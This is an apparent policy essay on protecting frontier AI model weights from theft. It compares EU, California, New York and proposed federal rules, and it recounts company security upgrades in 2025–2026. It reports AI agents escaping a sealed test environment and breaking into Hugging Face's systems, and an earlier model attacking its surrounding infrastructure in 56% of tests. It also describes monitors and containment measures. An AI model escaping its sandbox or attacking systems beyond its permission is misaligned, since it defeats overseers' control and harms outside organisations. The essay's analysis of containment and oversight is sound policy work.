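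Signatories promise to proceed with a model only if its risks, including the risk from theft, are acceptable. If a company admits that it can't stop a state from stealing its weights, the AI Office therefore has grounds to make the company explain why that risk is acceptable. There seems to be no public case of the AI Office rejecting such an explanation.

Developers have to submit a report only for models they plan to sell. They might therefore never have to submit one for a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company used internally without planning to release it, even though such a model can be more valuable to a thief than any model on sale.

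### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California enacted SB 53, its frontier AI law, in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish a framework covering, among other subjects, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers "by internal or external parties", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). It sets no minimum strength for that security. The legislature's stated aim was transparency, with safety depending partly on developers' own care (AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch".

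*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, lets developers remove details to protect their cybersecurity, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. This is better than an unexplained gap, but outsiders still can't judge the missing text.

SB 53 has already had some effect. OpenAI wrote its May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with the law, and the framework describes the company's weight security in more detail than before. But the law also penalizes developers that don't follow the frameworks they publish, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise only what it already does and to leave out a target it could miss, such as SL4.

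The duty to report incidents has a large gap, because a developer must report a theft of weights, within 15 days, only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly for research, the theft would probably not meet that condition. The kind of theft that most worries national security experts could therefore remain secret.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and approved a substantial amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The version signed in December came closer to a security standard than the amended one. It required a safety protocol with "reasonable" technical and physical cybersecurity protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*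 (2025). It also treated the theft or escape of weights as a possible safety incident, according to the National Law Review.

The amendment replaced the protocol with a framework much like California's. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the framework must cover how a developer uses cybersecurity to prevent the unauthorised transfer or modification of weights. The developer has to review it every year and publish material changes within 30 days. Although "reasonable" was vague, it would have given a court more basis for judging whether a company's protection was good enough than a duty to describe that protection does.

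The final version of New York's RAISE Act keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's. It omits the independent audits that appeared in earlier drafts and lowers the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Audits would have been particularly useful for weight security, because outsiders can't assess it by using the model.

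The Act also doesn't cover companies that only host other developers' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A cloud provider whose technicians could reach the weights therefore has no direct duty under the Act unless it also trains frontier models. The developer would have to control the risk from that access through its contract with the provider.

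### Federal measures and Anthropic's proposal

No US executive order, federal law or agency programme of 2026 seems to set a security level for model weights. Pozza, Scott and White write that New York's law is in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace varying state rules with federal legislation. Federal legislation could set a common standard or remove the state rules without replacing them with anything stronger.

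Some members of Congress were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Judging by its name, the bill is about stopping a dangerous model. That would do little about stolen weights, because a thief would run the copy on hardware that the developer can't switch off.

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed proposal, *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*. It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The training threshold is a tenth of New York's. Anthropic adds that dangerous models may take less computing power to train in future, so the law might eventually need a threshold based on models' abilities.

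Each covered company would need a security programme for its weights, infrastructure, internal processes and trusted partners. It would describe the programme publicly in general terms and give a government agency the details on request. It would also have to test its defences against outsiders and insiders, and tell the agency what types of weakness it had found and whether it had fixed them. It would have 15 days to report a theft of weights, even if no one had been hurt, which would close the gap in SB 53.

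Anthropic names sophisticated state actors among the likely thieves, but its proposed law does not require anyone to stop them. The law would require security "scaled to the consequences of compromise", without setting a RAND security level or a deadline. This is surprising because in February Anthropic had recommended one of those levels, SL4, across the industry for models that greatly speed up AI research. It said then that it could not commit to SL4 on its own because competitors might not follow, a problem that a legal requirement could solve.

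Anthropic also suggests several ways for the agency to block or deter unsafe models. The agency could act if a company skipped a required report, if the independent evaluation was inadequate, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. Poor weight security would justify action only if an evaluator decided that it made the overall risk too high.

| Measure | Minimum security level | Who sees the details | Deadline for reporting a theft | Status in December 2026 |
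|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | None; the developer names its attackers | AI Office | 5 days | Voluntary; the Commission can enforce the underlying law |
| California's SB 53 | None | The public, with redactions | 15 days, if the theft causes death or injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | None | The public, with redactions | 72 hours for incidents the Act covers | Takes effect in January 2027 |
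| Anthropic's federal proposal | None | A government agency, on request | 15 days | Proposal |

### Why Anthropic activated ASL-3

Anthropic made its first large security upgrade after a finding about its models' abilities in biology. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, was well below the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it had improved at some related tasks, so Anthropic decided to prepare stronger protections for its next leading model, Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 did clearly better, including on tests about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tried.

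After these results, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it activated ASL-3 without proof that it had. It said it might return to weaker protections if further tests were reassuring. It explained that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. A company that waited for proof could therefore leave a dangerous model weakly protected for months.

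The upgrade included more than 100 new security controls. People in security and related jobs made up 5.2% of Anthropic's staff, near the bottom of the 5–10% range that its ASL-3 standard anticipated. The company described its limits on outbound data as a step towards isolated networks, which it thought might eventually be necessary.

Anthropic's threshold helps explain why the upgrade excluded attackers working for a state that specifically targeted the company. The threshold concerned people with basic scientific training, who might gain a great deal from a model's help with a biological weapon. States can employ their own biologists, and Anthropic expected further tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase the harm they could do.

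That reasoning doesn't apply to every dangerous ability. A model that finds new software flaws could help even a skilled intelligence service carry out many more operations. A model that automates AI research could help a state build a competing AI programme. Findings that a model has these abilities therefore give developers a much stronger reason to defend against states.

### Anthropic's security drive in 2026

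Mythos, a model capable of hacking that Anthropic announced in April 2026, gave the company a reason to strengthen its security. Anthropic concluded that month that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, staff were using AI agents on a large scale, and the company was adding new infrastructure quickly. The security team started a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary.

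Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also temporarily left their training work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

Two of the results directly protect weights. Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and it set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. An intruder would need to find or create an exception to send the weights out.

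This is the best evidence that a model's abilities can lead a company to spend heavily on weight security. Anthropic gave up product development during a period of intense competition, months before the incidents of that summer. However, this is Anthropic's own account, and the model was only one of three reasons it gave. After this work, Anthropic's August risk report still excluded state attackers who use new chains of zero-day exploits.

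### OpenAI, Hugging Face and Astra

OpenAI made its largest known security changes after two events in the summer of 2026. First, agents it was testing on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym escaped a sealed test environment through an unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Second, OpenAI found that Astra, a model not involved in the break-in, might have Critical cyber capability.

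After the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a safer way to run code, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume.

OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August, after only a few days of striking results, and announced it the next day. Its response included stronger weight protection and encryption, a pause in some work on Astra, isolated test environments, restricted network access and more monitoring. OpenAI has not said what the new encryption covers, so outsiders can't tell whether the weights are now also encrypted while a chip uses them.

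By 18 August, OpenAI had removed shared services that an attacker might exploit, reduced the number of accounts with permanent privileges, and separated risky work from the internet and other internal networks. It also extended its monitoring of models. Automated detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

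OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Developers rarely publish such a figure for a security measure. The estimate is for monitoring models rather than protecting weights, but it shows that a leading company will accept a considerable cost when it believes a danger is immediate. According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that the changes were part of a broader tightening of standards, not just a reaction to the break-in.

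The restrictions on training were brief. On 28 August, three weeks after the first announcement, OpenAI restarted the large reinforcement learning run it had paused, though it kept some smaller experiments on hold. It released the model in September as GPT-6 Astra. In the system card, OpenAI (2026) called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

### Containing a model and keeping out a state

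OpenAI was mainly trying to keep its models from getting out, but a model that can discover unknown flaws resembles a state attacker already inside the network. During one test, Astra found and used two zero-day vulnerabilities in web browser software. A developer can't reliably contain such a model, or defend against an intelligence service, with security that depends on every program being free of flaws.

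Some controls, such as cutting a server off from the internet or giving accounts no permanent privileges, limit what both a model and a human intruder can exploit. Developers that worry about their own models therefore have a reason to adopt this protection, even though competition never gave them one.

Measures that contain a model only partly protect its weights from theft. A sandbox around a test may not protect a copy of the weights on another cluster. Monitoring a model's reasoning won't reveal an engineer bribed by a foreign intelligence service, and training the model better won't stop a technician from opening a server. Containment can also get easier as models become better behaved. In tests without its usual safeguards, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Such results could persuade a company to relax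 its containment, even though thieves would want the weights as much as before.

The security reviews reported in December still put OpenAI at or just below SL3, which suggests that these changes left much undone. The reviewers may have examined the company before all the new controls were working, but SL4 also requires hardware and buildings that OpenAI could not have added in four months.

### Whether rivals matched these steps

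Several developers improved their security after similar findings, perhaps independently. In June 2025, a month after Anthropic activated ASL-3, OpenAI described additional safeguards and security controls because its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. Anthropic's example may have made the decision easier, but both companies had models with similar abilities at about the same time, so OpenAI could have reached the same decision without that example.

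Anthropic again acted before OpenAI in 2026. It moved engineers to security in April, and Reuters reported that OpenAI did the same in August. Both companies also reduced permanent access and restricted outbound connections. But OpenAI gave Astra as its reason, and it acted only after its own tests had alarmed it. If it had been following Anthropic, it could have started the same work in the spring.

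The evidence that developers have learned is better for containment. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic then briefly paused internal hacking tests of unreleased models and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It also asked outside testers to isolate their systems from the internet by default and to check the isolation before each test. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked another organisation's system, but it doesn't seem to have announced a comparable change in its weight security.

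Google responded more mildly when Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. It tested more often and sped up its safeguards, according to a November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The comparison found no published safety framework from three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba. Without one, outsiders can't know whether a dangerous finding would change anything at these companies.

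If each developer strengthens security only after its own tests find dangerous capabilities, the whole industry will not be secure until the last capable developer has made such a finding. This approach also depends on every company looking hard for those capabilities and reporting them honestly, even though a worrying result can delay its own product.

### The case for mandates and government help

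A law could require all developers to improve security at the same time. No company would then have to pay for SL4 while its rivals saved the money, and none could attract customers by moving faster with weaker protection. Varian's and Hirshleifer's work on the weakest link supports this approach, because when a thief can choose among similar models, the public benefits most from better protection at the least secure developer.

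A common requirement would also give suppliers a larger market for security features. A chip maker has little reason to redesign its product for one customer. If every frontier developer needed the same feature by the same year, the chip maker could plan for it and spread the cost over many more chips.

Governments can provide help that companies can't buy. Intelligence agencies know which methods foreign services use, so they could test a developer's defences with similar methods. They could also warn a company about a particular employee or supplier. In its proposal, Anthropic supports trials of penetration tests run by government agencies or jointly with them, which would produce much better evidence than a published framework.

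A government could help developers before imposing a requirement. If it funded secure hardware and offered realistic tests, it would learn what SL4 costs and whether developers can work under it. It could then base the requirement on that experience.

### The case against

Cost is a serious objection because nobody has published a reliable estimate for SL4. A large company could probably pay for it, but a smaller competitor might have to leave the field or rent space from a larger one, which would leave the public dependent on fewer developers. A revenue threshold such as Anthropic's would exempt small companies, but a small company can also build a model worth stealing.

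A detailed law could also become outdated. RAND's experts disagreed about fundamentals at the highest security levels, and METR warned in its 2025 sample framework that measures for SL4 and above had not yet been developed. A law capping outbound data at 5% of the weights' size per year could have made it almost impossible to run a mass-market chatbot, while still leaving some kinds of theft possible. Companies would also have spent money on the controls listed in the law even after finding better ones.

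The EU Code avoids this by letting developers choose other controls that achieve the same purpose. But it also lets them choose which attackers to defend against, which gives them too much discretion. A better rule would specify the attackers and the deadline, leave the methods to the developer, and have independent testers try to steal the weights. It could start with SL3, which leading companies have nearly reached, and require SL4 a few years later for models that automate research or carry out advanced cyberattacks. Compliance would still be difficult to judge, since no tester can fully imitate a determined state.

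State control is the hardest objection to answer. If an agency can inspect a developer's most sensitive systems, vet its staff and block its models, the government could use that power to favour a political ally, punish a critic or demand access to a model for its own purposes. Anthropic suggests making the agency go to court, limiting the grounds on which it can act, and requiring equal treatment of equally capable models. These limits would help against public orders, but less against informal pressure on a company that depends on the government for secure buildings and intelligence.

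Government access also creates a security risk. An agency that collected every developer's unredacted plans would hold a guide to the whole industry's weaknesses, and a foreign intelligence service would try to steal it. Inspectors could reduce this risk by reading the plans at each company's offices and keeping only their conclusions.

A national law also can't protect models developed elsewhere. If American companies reached SL4 and an equally capable foreign developer stayed at SL2, thieves would target the foreign developer. The law would still protect the American companies' lead and keep some of the most dangerous models out of a rival's hands. But the public would benefit less than the law's supporters might expect, unless other countries adopted similar rules.
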